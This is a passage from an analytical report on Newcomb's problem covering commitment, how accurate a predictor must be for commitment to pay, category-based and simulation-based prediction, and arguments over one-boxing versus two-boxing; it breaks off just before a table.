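In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn argues that followers of CDT should take one box. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality was itself poor rationality. He represents the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, separately from the act. He agrees that in the toxin puzzle, someone who decides only when the glass is in front of him should not drink. But a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and it should be a decision to drink because the reward outweighs the illness. He counts refusing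 to reconsider as part of having decided.

He draws Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the decision comes first and causes both the forecast and the act, CDT recommends deciding on one box. In Ellery Eells's earlier diagram, an unknown factor causes both the forecast and the decision. There, an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast from its act, and should take both boxes. Spohn makes a similar distinction about smoking. He accepts CDT's usual advice in the gene case. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

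People may first hear of Newcomb's problem when they are already in front of the boxes, apparently too late to commit before the prediction. Spohn answers that they may begin deliberating only then and discover that they were "committed to one-box all along". People have beliefs about questions they have never considered, such as whether polar bears live in Africa, and he thinks they can have decisions in the same way. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

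Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a decision as a process extended in time, like a golf swing. A golfer with a sore shoulder would like to stop her swing as soon as she has hit the ball, since the rest of the swing can't change the shot. But a golfer who reasons like this keeps hitting bad shots, because a good first half of a swing is part of a movement that includes the follow-through. Similarly, they argue, a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices are connected over time, so the state of mind that the predictor finds at the interview also leads to the choice. They therefore deny that a woman who took one box and won $1,000,000 would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. They limit the argument to predictors whose success is no accident.

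Neal objects that both accounts contradict common sense, since people can reconsider a long-held view and reach a quite different conclusion. He requires that the agent in the problem be free to do so and have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Without that time, the agent's deliberation might still influence the forecast, and there would be no reason for CDT and EDT to give different answers. He therefore dismisses a proposal to forecast choices from brain signals that appear about 0.4 seconds before a person is aware of deciding.

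People do change their minds, but if a predictor is accurate, they must rarely do so unpredictably. If one participant in five reversed an earlier inclination in a way that no examination could foresee, the predictor could be right about at most four in five. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time must foresee most reversals, so the participants' earlier states must largely determine their later thinking. Neal's objection is therefore strongest against moderately accurate predictors.

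A follower of CDT has another objection, however accurate the predictor is. Even if an earlier state of the agent caused both the forecast and the choice, that state is now in the past. Deliberating now may reveal that the agent was already committed to one box, but it cannot create that earlier commitment. A contestant who knows about the game at the interview can still commit in time, just as the golfer chooses her whole swing before it starts. A contestant who first hears of the game in front of the boxes can no longer influence the forecast.

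### If the predictor might still move last

In all these cases the predictor finishes its work before the agent acts. EPFL's *Newcomb's Paradox Resolved! Paper to appear in Theory and Decision* (2016) describes a variant by Thomas Weber, a professor there, in which the agent is not sure of this. The agent assigns probability p to the predictor's being able to see the choice and then change what is in the opaque box before the agent collects. If m is the amount in the opaque box at the start, whether $0 or $1,000,000, the two options are worth

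One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × m

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × m.

The terms in m are equal, so taking one box is better whenever p is above $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1 percent. CDT gives the same answer, because there is now some chance that the act determines the contents. If the predictor knows p, it can work out the agent's choice and set the box correctly from the start. An agent with p at 0.2 percent gets $1,000,000, while one with p at 0.05 percent gets $1,000.

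EPFL presents this as a resolution of the paradox, but the disagreement remains for anyone who fully accepts the standard problem's stipulation that the contents cannot change, because p is then zero. Weber's threshold is more useful as a measure of how firmly a person has to believe that stipulation. Anyone who sees one chance in 500 of a hidden trapdoor has an ordinary causal reason to take one box.

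The same arithmetic applies to an agent that does not know whether the predictor has examined it yet. Suppose the predictor never errs and the agent would take both boxes if it stayed free. If the agent binds itself to one box, it gives up $1,000 for certain and secures the million only if the predictor has not yet examined it. A follower of CDT should therefore bind itself if it thinks the chance of that is more than 0.1 percent.

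## How accurate a prediction must be for commitment to pay

An agent that commits before the predictor looks can still lose money by committing if the predictor often misreads what it sees. How accurate the predictor must be depends on the sums at stake. With the usual sums in Newcomb's problem, it needs to be right only slightly more than half the time.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

Let M be the large prize, K the small one and c the cost of committing. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability a if the agent has committed to one box, and with probability b if it has not. An agent without a commitment will take both boxes. Ex ante, the two courses are worth

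Commit: a × M − c

Do not commit: b × M + K.

Committing therefore pays if

M(a − b) > K + c.

Commitment can raise an agent's expected winnings even if the predictor is wrong about most agents who commit. Suppose it puts $1 million in the opaque box for 2 percent of agents who commit and 1 percent of those who don't. Nearly everyone who commits finds the box empty, but committing raises the expected amount in it by $10,000, and the agent gives up only $1,000.

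If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, a is R and b is 1 − R, so a − b is 2R − 1. The condition becomes

R > ½ × [1 + (K + c)/M].

If the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000 and committing is free, R must exceed 0.5005. If committing costs $300,000, the price of the contract Everitt and colleagues considered, R must exceed 0.6505. Neal notes that some versions of the problem make the large prize only a hundred or even ten times the small one, perhaps so that utility is more plausibly proportional to money. At ten times, R must exceed 0.55 if committing is free.

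Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same threshold for an agent already facing the choice. He averages the probability that the prediction is right if the agent takes the thousand and the probability that it is right if the agent declines it. EDT recommends declining if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The average equals (1 + a − b)/2, so the condition is equivalent to a − b > r.

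Lewis's probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief about the forecast, given each act. But when a follower of CDT is deciding whether to commit, a − b must be the difference that committing would make to the forecast. That difference is zero for Sjölander's predictor that goes only by age.

Lewis allows that r may be somewhat higher than 0.001 if extra money matters less to people the more they have. The effect is small. Suppose someone has $50,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. The first thousand is then worth about 0.65 percent as much to her as the million, and R must exceed about 0.502.

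### The hitchhiker and the coin toss

In Parfit's hitchhiker, let M be the value of rescue, K the payment, and c the cost of committing to pay. The driver rescues a committed traveller with probability a and an uncommitted one with probability b. Committing is worth a(M − K) − c and not committing is worth bM, so committing is better if M(a − b) > aK + c.

This threshold is slightly lower than in Newcomb's problem because the traveller pays only if the driver takes him, whereas a committed one-boxer gives up the thousand even when the opaque box is empty. The lower threshold also applies to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem if the agent commits to taking one box only when it sees the million.

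The driver in Yudkowsky and Soares's version detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, and being left in the desert costs the traveller $1,000,000. If the driver recognises honest promises equally well, a traveller who would pay the $1,000 loses $10,990 on average, and one who would not loses $990,000. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers a driver who detects lies only 70 percent of the time. On the same assumption about honest promises, the average losses are $300,700 and $700,000. Honesty is worth less with the less accurate driver, but still nearly $400,000.

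In *Counterfactual Mugging*, M is the $10,000 that Omega may pay on heads and K is the $100 it requests on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth ½aM − ½K − c, and not committing is worth ½bM. Committing is therefore worth more if M(a − b) > K + 2c. The cost of committing, c, is doubled because the agent bears it whichever way the coin lands, whereas M can be paid only on heads and K only on tails.

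| Problem | Committing pays ex ante if | Difference needed with the usual sums and c = 0 | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | M(a − b) > K + c | a − b > 0.001 | R > 0.5005 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | M(a − b) > aK + c | a − b > 0.001a | R > 0.50025 |
| Counterfactual mugging | M(a − b) > K + 2c | a − b > 0.01 | R > 0.505 |

The last threshold also depends on the probability of heads. If it were only 10 percent, the agent would be nine times as likely to lose $100 as to have a chance at the $10,000, so the required difference would rise to 0.09 and the required accuracy to 0.545.

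### The threshold in bits

Mutual information measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another. The unit is the bit, which is what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. For a forecast f and an act x, the mutual information is

I = Σ P(f, x) × log₂ [P(f, x) / (P(f) × P(x))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of forecast and act. If both acts are equally likely and the predictor is equally accurate about each, this simplifies to

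I = 1 + R log₂ R + (1 − R) log₂ (1 − R).

A perfect forecast carries one bit of information about the act, and a coin toss carries none. At R = 0.5005, a forecast carries about 0.0000007 bits, so it would take about 1.4 million such forecasts, each about a different agent, to carry one bit in total about what those agents do. A forecast carries 0.007 bits at R = 0.55, 0.03 bits at 0.6 and 0.53 bits at 0.9. These figures were calculated for this report and do not come from Lewis or Neal.

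When R is close to one half, I is roughly 0.72 × (a − b)². The threshold for a free commitment is a − b = K/M, so the information needed is roughly proportional to the square of K/M. If the large prize grows tenfold and the small one stays the same, the predictor needs about a hundredth as much information.

It would be hard to establish that a predictor was this good, because an observer would need about four million forecasts before an accuracy of 0.5005 stood two standard errors above one half. An agent can still have reason to commit without such a record, because the formula uses the agent's expected value of a − b. If the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the predictor is right 60 percent of the time, and otherwise expects pure guesswork, the expected difference is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which is twice what commitment requires.

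Bits measure how strongly the forecast and the act are related, but not whether the forecast tends to match the act. A predictor that was always wrong would provide a full bit of information, yet a − b would be −1, and an agent that committed to one box would always find it empty.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and a predictor predicts "two boxes" for everyone. It is right 99 percent of the time, but it never fills the opaque box, so a and b are both zero. An agent that committed to one box would give up $1,000 and gain nothing.

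According to Neal, the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted "highly accurate" in this overall sense and concluded that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution. Neal thinks it is more natural to require the same accuracy for people who take one box and people who take two. Accuracy defined this way measures the predictor's skill regardless of how common each choice is.

One of Neal's examples shows how far the two measures can diverge. In his population, 15 percent of people take one box. The population is divided into two groups, and the predictor can tell which group a person belongs to. One-boxers make up 5 percent of the larger group and 55 percent of the smaller. The table compares the predictor that always predicts two boxes with two that use the groups.

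| Forecasting rule | Right overall | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "two boxes" | 85% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| The commoner choice in each group | 87% | 73% | 89% | 0.63 |
| Partly random, with equal accuracy for both choices | 77% | 77% | 77% | 0.54 |

The predictor in the last row predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14 percent of the larger group. It makes more mistakes than one that always predicts two-boxing, but one-boxers are far more likely than two-boxers to find the million. Here a and b are rates observed among people who make each choice, not effects of committing.

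A second confusion is about what the accuracy figure is a percentage of. Schmidtz and Wright credit Levi with the point that "right 90 percent of the time" may naturally mean that 90 percent of the people predicted to take one box do so. This doesn't imply that 90 percent of the people who take one box were predicted to do so.

Suppose a predictor examines 1,000 people and forecasts one-boxing for only ten, of whom nine take one box. Of the other 990, 891 take both boxes and 99 take one. Each kind of forecast is right 90 percent of the time, but only nine of the 108 people who took one box found the million, so a is about 0.083. One of the 892 two-boxers found it, so b is about 0.001. The difference of 0.082 is enough for commitment to pay with the usual prizes, but it would be too small if the large prize were only ten times the small one. The difference is 0.8 for a predictor that is 90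 percent accurate in the usual sense, which means it correctly forecasts 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers.

### Policies that leave the act to chance

An agent could also commit to a policy of taking one box with some probability p. If f(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box for an agent with this policy, the policy is worth

V(p) = M × f(p) + K × (1 − p).

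The best p depends on how the predictor responds to it. Neal mentions a proposal by Scott Aaronson in which f(p) = p, so the chance of a full box equals the chance of one-boxing. Each extra percentage point of one-boxing then adds $10,000 to the expected contents of the opaque box and costs $10 from the transparent one, so the best policy is always to take one box. Such a predictor can be right about the act only half the time, as it is when the agent decides by tossing a fair coin.

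Now suppose the predictor fills the box whenever p, the agent's probability of taking only one box, is at least one half. The best policy is to take one box exactly half the time, which secures the million and adds the thousand on half of all occasions. This policy is worth $1,000,500 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for always taking one box. But if there is more than a 1 in 2,000 chance that the predictor will mistake a p of one half for something lower, the agent does better to take one box every time. If the predictor requires p to be strictly above one half, no policy is best, because the agent could always do better by moving p closer to one half.

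Nozick ruled out randomising by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise. Neal sees no good reason for this rule and compares it to penalising participants whose reasoning involves logarithms. He also shows that when participants randomise, a predictor can know all their policies and still get some of their acts wrong. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, the rest do so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, and each prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right.

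A participant who has settled on a 0.8 chance of taking only the opaque box can work out that the box is full. As in the transparent version, EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, whatever the outcome of her chance device. Yet in advance, her policy had an expected value of $1,000,200, compared with $800 for a policy of 0.2. The value of committing depends on how well the predictor distinguishes policies, and a predictor can distinguish them perfectly while mispredicting one act in five.

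*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an artificial agent against a predictor whose response lies on a straight line. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents that cannot assign a probability to every hypothesis, and that choose the policy with the best worst-case expected value. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. With α for the predictor's accuracy, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

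p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).

Substituting this into the formula for V(p) gives

V(p) = 11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11).

The coefficient of p changes sign at α = 0.55, the threshold for a prize ratio of ten. The best policy is to always take one box when α is above this threshold and to always take both when it is below. At 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from taking both boxes to taking one at this threshold and earned the best available reward at each level of accuracy.

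The formula also shows that a slightly informative predictor is worse for the agent than a useless one. If the predictor guesses at random, the agent takes both boxes and expects $6. As accuracy rises to 0.55, the agent's best expected reward falls to $5.50, because the predictor leaves the box empty more often for an agent that takes both. Above 0.55 the reward rises, reaching $6 again at an accuracy of 0.6.

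The experiment confirms that the program finds the best policy, but it doesn't show that the program can discover what the predictor is doing. The researchers gave the agent the full payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also built in the assumption that the forecast responds to the agent's policy.

### Nozick on a predictor that is right 60 percent of the time

Neal quotes Nozick's remark that if the probability of a correct prediction were only 0.6, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes." Yet at that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. Neal disagrees with Nozick and thinks many people would take only one box.

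Later philosophers have mostly used higher figures. Neal cites Gallow, Arntzenius and Ahmed for predictors right 90 percent of the time, and Ahmed and Price for one right 95 percent. But he points out that Ahmed and Price's argument, that one-boxers have a better average return, applies equally at 51 percent, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. Lewis agrees that the dispute arises even if the prediction process does little better than chance, although he would take the thousand however reliable it was.

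Neal describes an experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky that gives some evidence of what people do, though not at 0.6. They offered 40 participants a box with 20 points and another that might hold 250, and let them take both or only the second. They said that a computer program had predicted the choices, and that 92 percent of people who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. The stated difference was therefore 0.75, far more than the 0.08 EDT needs to favor taking one box, but 35 percent of participants took both. The program didn't exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of how people would choose with a million at stake.

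Neal suggests one reason accuracy might matter to people even above the threshold. Someone who hears that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time may suspect that she belongs to an unusual minority to whom the figure doesn't apply. This is harder to believe if the figure is 99.99 percent. But even at an accuracy of 60 percent, she would have to be more than 99.5 percent sure that the predictor was merely guessing in her case to justify taking both boxes under EDT.

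People who take one box at an accuracy of 0.99 and both at 0.6 therefore don't seem to follow either theory, since EDT switches at 0.5005 and CDT never switches. Nozick later wrote that it would be unreasonable to be absolutely confident in any one principle of decision. Schmidtz and Wright support this by varying the small prize. Someone fully confident in the argument for two boxes would take both even if the transparent box held a dollar, and someone fully confident in expected utility, they say, would take only the opaque box even if the transparent one held close to $1 million. With their 90 percent predictor, however, EDT recommends both boxes once the transparent box holds more than $800,000.

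Being uncertain which theory is right would not by itself explain Nozick's prediction. Suppose someone multiplies the advantage that each theory assigns to its preferred option by her confidence in that theory, and chooses the option with the larger result. If she is equally confident in both theories, she takes one box whenever R exceeds 0.501. For her to keep taking both boxes until R reached 0.6, her confidence in EDT would have to be only half a percent.

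## Which facts about an agent are enough to predict it

With the usual prizes, a predictor in Newcomb's problem has to be right only slightly more than half the time before commitment can increase the agent's expected winnings. Someone who knew only a person's occupation, or how she had answered a few earlier questions, might be that accurate. But some evidence that is good enough for a forecast cannot be changed by a commitment, and if the predictor relies on such evidence, the agent gains nothing by committing.

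### Counting policies

If an agent may make any one of n observations and has k acts to choose from, it has k^n possible policies. With three observations and two acts, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. If all eight are equally likely, a predictor needs the answers to three yes-or-no questions, or 3 bits, to identify the agent's policy.

If an agent has two possible actions and its choice may depend on twenty yes-or-no facts, there are about a million combinations of facts, and a predictor could need about a million bits to identify the whole policy. But if the predictor already knows that the agent will act the same way whatever the agent learns, only two policies remain, and one bit is enough to tell them apart.

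A predictor usually needs to know only the parts of an agent's policy that the predictor's own behaviour depends on. An agent facing the transparent version of Newcomb's problem has four possible policies, so specifying one takes 2 bits. If the predictor fills the box for any agent that would take one box on seeing it full, it needs to know only what the agent would do in that case, which takes 1 bit. Similarly, Omega needs to know only whether the agent would pay on tails, and Parfit's driver only whether the traveller would pay in town.

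These counts measure only how much information the predictor needs. Learning even one bit about what a stranger will do next week may require a great deal of evidence.

### What a commitment saves the predictor

A kidnapper wants to predict whether a government will pay a ransom. The government will decide after learning whether there are many hostages, whether an election is near and whether a rescue is feasible. These three facts can combine in eight ways, and a policy specifies whether to pay in each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible policies and it takes 8 bits to identify one. A kidnapper who knew the policy would still have to forecast the three facts to predict the decision.

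Suppose a law makes it impossible for the government to pay a ransom. A kidnapper can then predict a refusal by reading the law, without understanding how ministers think or what they will learn. The forecast is still one bit, pay or refuse, but in this sense a visible and reliable commitment reduces what a predictor must know to make it.

The kidnapper must still know that the commitment is real and that it covers the case. A ban on ransoms might not cover a prisoner exchange or a payment by the hostage's family. Suppose he is 90 percent sure that the law is effective and applies, and thinks the government is equally likely to refuse or pay if it isn't or doesn't. He should then be 95 percent sure that the government will refuse. If he is only 50 percent sure about the law, that falls to 75 percent.

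A predictor needs to know more about an agent if the agent's commitment has exceptions. If a firm pledges to match any price cut unless its costs rise, its rivals still have to forecast its costs.

### Population rates

The crudest evidence about what an agent will do is how often people in general take one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the earlier figures. Of 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in 1974, 74 percent would take one box, and so would 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson. In the paper's own first study, 84 of 99 people were one-boxers, but in its second, only 31 of 92 were.

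Participants in the two studies read almost the same story. The second study's version added that the predicting machine collects its information before the participant arrives. The second study also checked that participants understood all four possible outcomes, while the first asked only about the two in which the machine is right. Because the second study also recruited from a different website, it is hard to tell which change mattered. A predictor that used the first study's rate to forecast one-boxing for everyone in the second would have been wrong for two in three participants.

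A fixed forecast can also become more accurate without the predictor learning anything. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a guaranteed $1 and a second box holding $3 or nothing, and told them, falsely, that an AI system had predicted their choice. In one study, participants played five rounds with feedback, and for half of them the supposed forecast was always two boxes. By the last round, 69 percent of this group took both boxes, as forecast. The forecast was the same for everyone in the group, so no participant could have changed it by committing.

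### Neal's category scheme

Groups may differ in how they choose. In a survey of philosophers that *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites, about 31 percent favoured one box and 40 percent favoured both. People online have also speculated about other groups, as in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* But Naito and Shirado found no association between choice and sociodemographic variables, though people who knew more about AI or were more willing to take risks were more likely to take one box. The missing association is weak evidence against using social categories to predict choices. With the usual prizes, even a difference of a fifth of a percentage point would be enough, and their studies were far too small to detect that.

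Neal explains how a predictor with money and few scruples could use categories to predict people's choices. It sorts people by attributes such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 categories. The predictor samples the population to find each category's share. To find out how often people in each category take one box, it uses faked evidence of its accuracy to convince a sample that they face a genuine Newcomb problem, then watches what they do. Asking them isn't enough, because people may choose differently when the money is real.

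Next, the predictor calculates how accurate it could be with these rates. If it cannot reach the accuracy it claimed, it repeats the experiment on new people, claiming a lower accuracy each time, until the claim matches what it can achieve. It can then run real Newcomb problems and tell participants its true accuracy. Twenty attributes would produce more than a million categories, too many to sample separately. Neal suggests a statistical model in which the attributes and the choice interact only in pairs, which reduces the quantities to estimate from about two million to 231.

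Neal's example of a population with two groups shows how the predictor makes its forecasts. The larger group is 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members one-box. In the smaller group, 55 percent do. As shares of the whole population, the larger group therefore has 4 percent one-boxers and 76 percent two-boxers, and the smaller group has 11 percent one-boxers and 9 percent two-boxers.

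Forecasting the commoner choice in each group would make the predictor more accurate about two-boxers than about one-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and, using a chance device, for a fraction p of the larger. Its accuracy is then

for one-boxers: (0.04p + 0.11)/0.15

for two-boxers: 0.76(1 − p)/0.85.

The two accuracies are equal when p is about 0.139, and both are then 0.770. No other pair of forecasting probabilities makes them equal at a higher value. Someone's group gives only about 0.18 bits of information about her choice, but at this accuracy EDT values taking one box at about $770,000 and taking both at $231,000.

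A predictor that must be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers sometimes has to forecast against the majority to be as accurate as possible. In another of Neal's examples, all the one-boxers belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 40 percent of that group take one box. The predictor does best by forecasting one-boxing for 94 percent of the group, although most of its members take both boxes.

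### Joining a group and making a commitment

Suppose a woman in the larger group of the first example binds herself, the night before, to take one box. If the predictor records only her group, her chance of finding the million is still 14 percent, so she gives up $1,000 without improving that chance. The same is true with Sjölander's predictor that used only age.

She would do much better to join the smaller group before the predictor examines her, because the million would then be certain and she could take both boxes. She can switch if the groups differ in whether people have taken a philosophy course, but not if they differ in place of birth. If many people switched groups, the rates would change and the predictor would have to estimate them again.

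A predictor that wanted to reward commitment could treat people who had bound themselves as a separate category. It would then need to find out whether they had really done so, as the kidnapper needed to find out about the law.

### When an agent knows its category

A participant who knows her group and the forecasting rule no longer faces Newcomb's problem. In the larger group, her chance of finding the million is about 13.9 percent whether she takes one box or both. Taking one box is worth about $139,000 to her and taking both is worth about $140,000, under EDT as well as CDT. In the smaller group, she knows that the opaque box is full. Her choice no longer gives her evidence about the contents, because it could only have been evidence about her group, which she already knows.

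Neal finds this mistake in a story by Viger and colleagues that mocks two-boxers. A philosophy student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The predictor had asked her only whether she was a philosophy student, and she could tell from her classmates' reactions that nearly all such students take both. She could therefore work out that the opaque box was empty, and was right to take the thousand.

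Pruss (2025) applies the same reasoning to character. Someone who knows she has the character of a one-boxer can infer that the million is in the opaque box, so she should take both boxes, though she expects not to. He compares this failure to weakness of will. He thinks the conclusion should be uncontroversial, but notes that some people would take one box even if they could see the million, as followers of updateless choice would.

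If a participant doesn't know her category, the Newcomb problem can arise even if she knows every other detail of the scheme. Few people know their own brain volume, for example. Taking one box is then evidence that she belongs to a group for which the predictor usually fills the box, and her probability that the forecast is right equals the predictor's overall accuracy. Neal also considers an intermediate case, in which a participant knows that her group is 20 percent of the population and that the predictor is right 70 percent of the time, but has no idea how either group chooses. She should be about 63 percent sure that the forecast was right in her case, or 72 percent if she belongs to the other 80 percent of the population. EDT still recommends one box.

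A participant's private knowledge is harder for the predictor to handle. She may think that a strange religious upbringing, or a clever argument she has just thought of, makes her unlike others in her category. Neal suggests that the predictor keep its categories secret and narrow, so that what seems unusual to her may be common within her category.

### Past choices

An agent's own record may help predict it better than its social group does. In an experiment in Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), participants had just answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, and a fictitious program had supposedly used the pattern of their answers to predict whether they would take one box.

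Neal reports that Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that, using only the earlier answers, would have correctly predicted 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. He thinks this probably overstates how well the rule would do with new people, because the researchers chose and tested it on the same 40 responses. There were also only 14 two-boxers, so a single person changes the second figure by seven percentage points. Still, he finds it plausible that a real program could have done significantly better than chance.

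Neal denies that the participants faced a genuine Newcomb problem. The claimed accuracy differed between the two choices, though he considers this minor. Participants had no good reason to believe in the program, and with so little at stake they may have cared about something other than money. They had little time to think, since the whole session took about 40 minutes. Nobody knows whether they thought the claimed accuracy still applied to them once they had made up their minds. These objections matter less to the question of whether earlier answers can predict later ones.

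Past choices are also limited as evidence of commitment, because a participant's answers could not reveal her decision to take one box if she made it after the last Prisoner's Dilemma question.

### Decision theories and visible commitments

A decision theory is a short rule that can generate a very long policy. A predictor that knows an agent follows CDT, and knows its beliefs and the payoffs, can work out what the agent will do in new situations. If the agent follows EDT, the predictor must also know what the agent will see, because in Newcomb's problem an EDT agent takes one box when the million is hidden and both when it is visible.

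Most people are harder to classify. On average, Naito and Shirado's participants estimated that the AI was right about 62 percent of the time. With the study's prizes, EDT recommends taking one box only if the AI's accuracy exceeds two thirds, yet more than 40 percent of them took one box. Their accuracy estimates did not differ significantly from those of participants who took both.

Inferring a person's decision theory from her choice is also risky. A reflective follower of CDT who had forgotten what she chose would hope to learn that she had taken one box, because she would then probably be rich. But in the second study in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn that they had taken both boxes. They chose as CDT recommends, but apparently without distinguishing the better choice from the better news, a distinction that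 CDT's defenders consider crucial.

Neal adds that people make mistakes about decision theory and may persist in them for decades. A good predictor therefore needs to know which rule a person will use, and how well she will apply it, more than which rule is correct.

| Evidence | What the predictor must find out | Can a new commitment change the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Population rate | How often people take one box | No |
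| Social category | The agent's group and how that group chooses | Only if it changes the agent's category |
| Past choices | The agent's record and how it relates to the new choice | Only if it affects choices that go into the record |
| Decision theory | The theory, the agent's beliefs and the payoffs | Yes, if the predictor knows how it alters the theory or the payoffs |
| Visible commitment | Whether it is real and covers the case | Yes |

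In each row, the commitment has to come before the predictor finishes collecting its evidence.

### Whether to take both boxes when the forecast comes from categories

The two-category example also shows why one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about averages. The table gives the average winnings of each kind of participant.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
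| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers do $1,000 better than one-boxers in each group but much worse overall, because 73 percent of one-boxers and only 11 percent of two-boxers belong to the smaller group. Ahmed, who defends EDT, relies on the bottom row. *Newcomb University* quotes him as saying he is as sure that one-boxing will enrich us as he is that water will wet us. Neal thinks participants should take both boxes, even if they don't know which group they are in.

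Neal builds up to this from the smoking gene problem. Some followers of EDT say that a craving for cigarettes already reveals the gene, so a person who notices her craving learns nothing more from smoking and may as well smoke. Neal changes the story so that everyone has the craving, and the gene instead influences which decision rule people use. The person then sees no sign of whether she has the gene before she decides, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because abstaining cannot remove the gene.

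His next case is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves all the opaque boxes empty otherwise. Participants know that 80 percent of people would make the same choice, but not which choice. If a participant sees herself as typical and thinks either majority equally likely beforehand, taking one box should make her 80 percent sure that the million is there. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the argument that one-boxers end up richer does not apply.

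Neal sees the standard problem with categories as the same kind of case with more complicated causes. He imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families who differ in religion, diet and reading, any of which might be related to how they choose. He thinks that if a participant knew exactly how these influences linked her choice to the forecast, she would clearly do better to take both boxes. Because this holds whatever the links are, she should take both boxes even if she doesn't know them. He suspects that people take one box partly because they cannot picture so many possible causes.

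Pollock gives a similar argument about a genetic test. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene, and a participant can pay $500 to learn which variant she has. She would take both boxes whatever the result, so she should take both now and save the $500. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem she faces. Her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box only until she learns the result, so different acts may be rational before and after the test. Anyone who assumes that this evidence matters only if it reflects a causal influence is already assuming that evidential decision theory is wrong.

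Neal answers with his smoking story, in which a follower of EDT would apparently pay for a test and then smoke regardless of the result, which he finds irrational. But whether EDT recommends paying depends on what buying the test indicates. With a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time, taking one box untested is worth $800,000 under EDT. Buying Pollock's test and then taking both boxes is worth more only if buyers have more than a 79.95 percent chance of a full box. If buyers are like everyone else and half of all boxes are full, a follower of EDT should refuse the test even if it is free.

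## Prediction by simulating the agent, and its limits

A predictor that sorts people into categories relies on the past behavior of similar people. As its descriptions become more detailed, it finds fewer similar people, and nobody on record resembles someone described down to the strength of each synapse. The predictor could instead copy the participant, show the copy two boxes and see what it does. In 1979, Lewis called this the best example of a process that could predict his choice.

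### Whether near-perfect accuracy requires a copy

Neal argues that a predictor could be right 99.99 percent of the time only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail, along with the room they are in. Some people waver, and their decision may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether their pencil lead breaks during a calculation. If even one participant in 100 were like this and the predictor could only guess their choice, it could not be that accurate.

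This argument is convincing for a varied population of people who are free to reconsider, but it doesn't apply to every agent. If a program's only instruction is to take one box, anyone who reads it knows what it will do without running it. A predictor also wouldn't need to simulate someone bound by an effective contract to take one box, just as the kidnapper didn't need to study how ministers think once ransoms were banned. Neal himself says that perfectly rational participants would be trivial to predict because they would all choose the same way, and he excludes such populations from Newcomb's problem.

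Even a choice that surprises the agent can be easy to predict. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know what she will do until she adds them up, but a predictor that knows her rule needs only her phone number. A full simulation is necessary only when there is no shorter way to work out what the agent will do.

### An agent that may be the copy

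Simulation also changes the problem the agent faces. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of the agent would be conscious and have thoughts like hers. While she deliberates, she cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the box.

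Suppose the predictor runs one copy of the participant, the participant thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the real one, and the copy wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. The table shows what the real participant receives.

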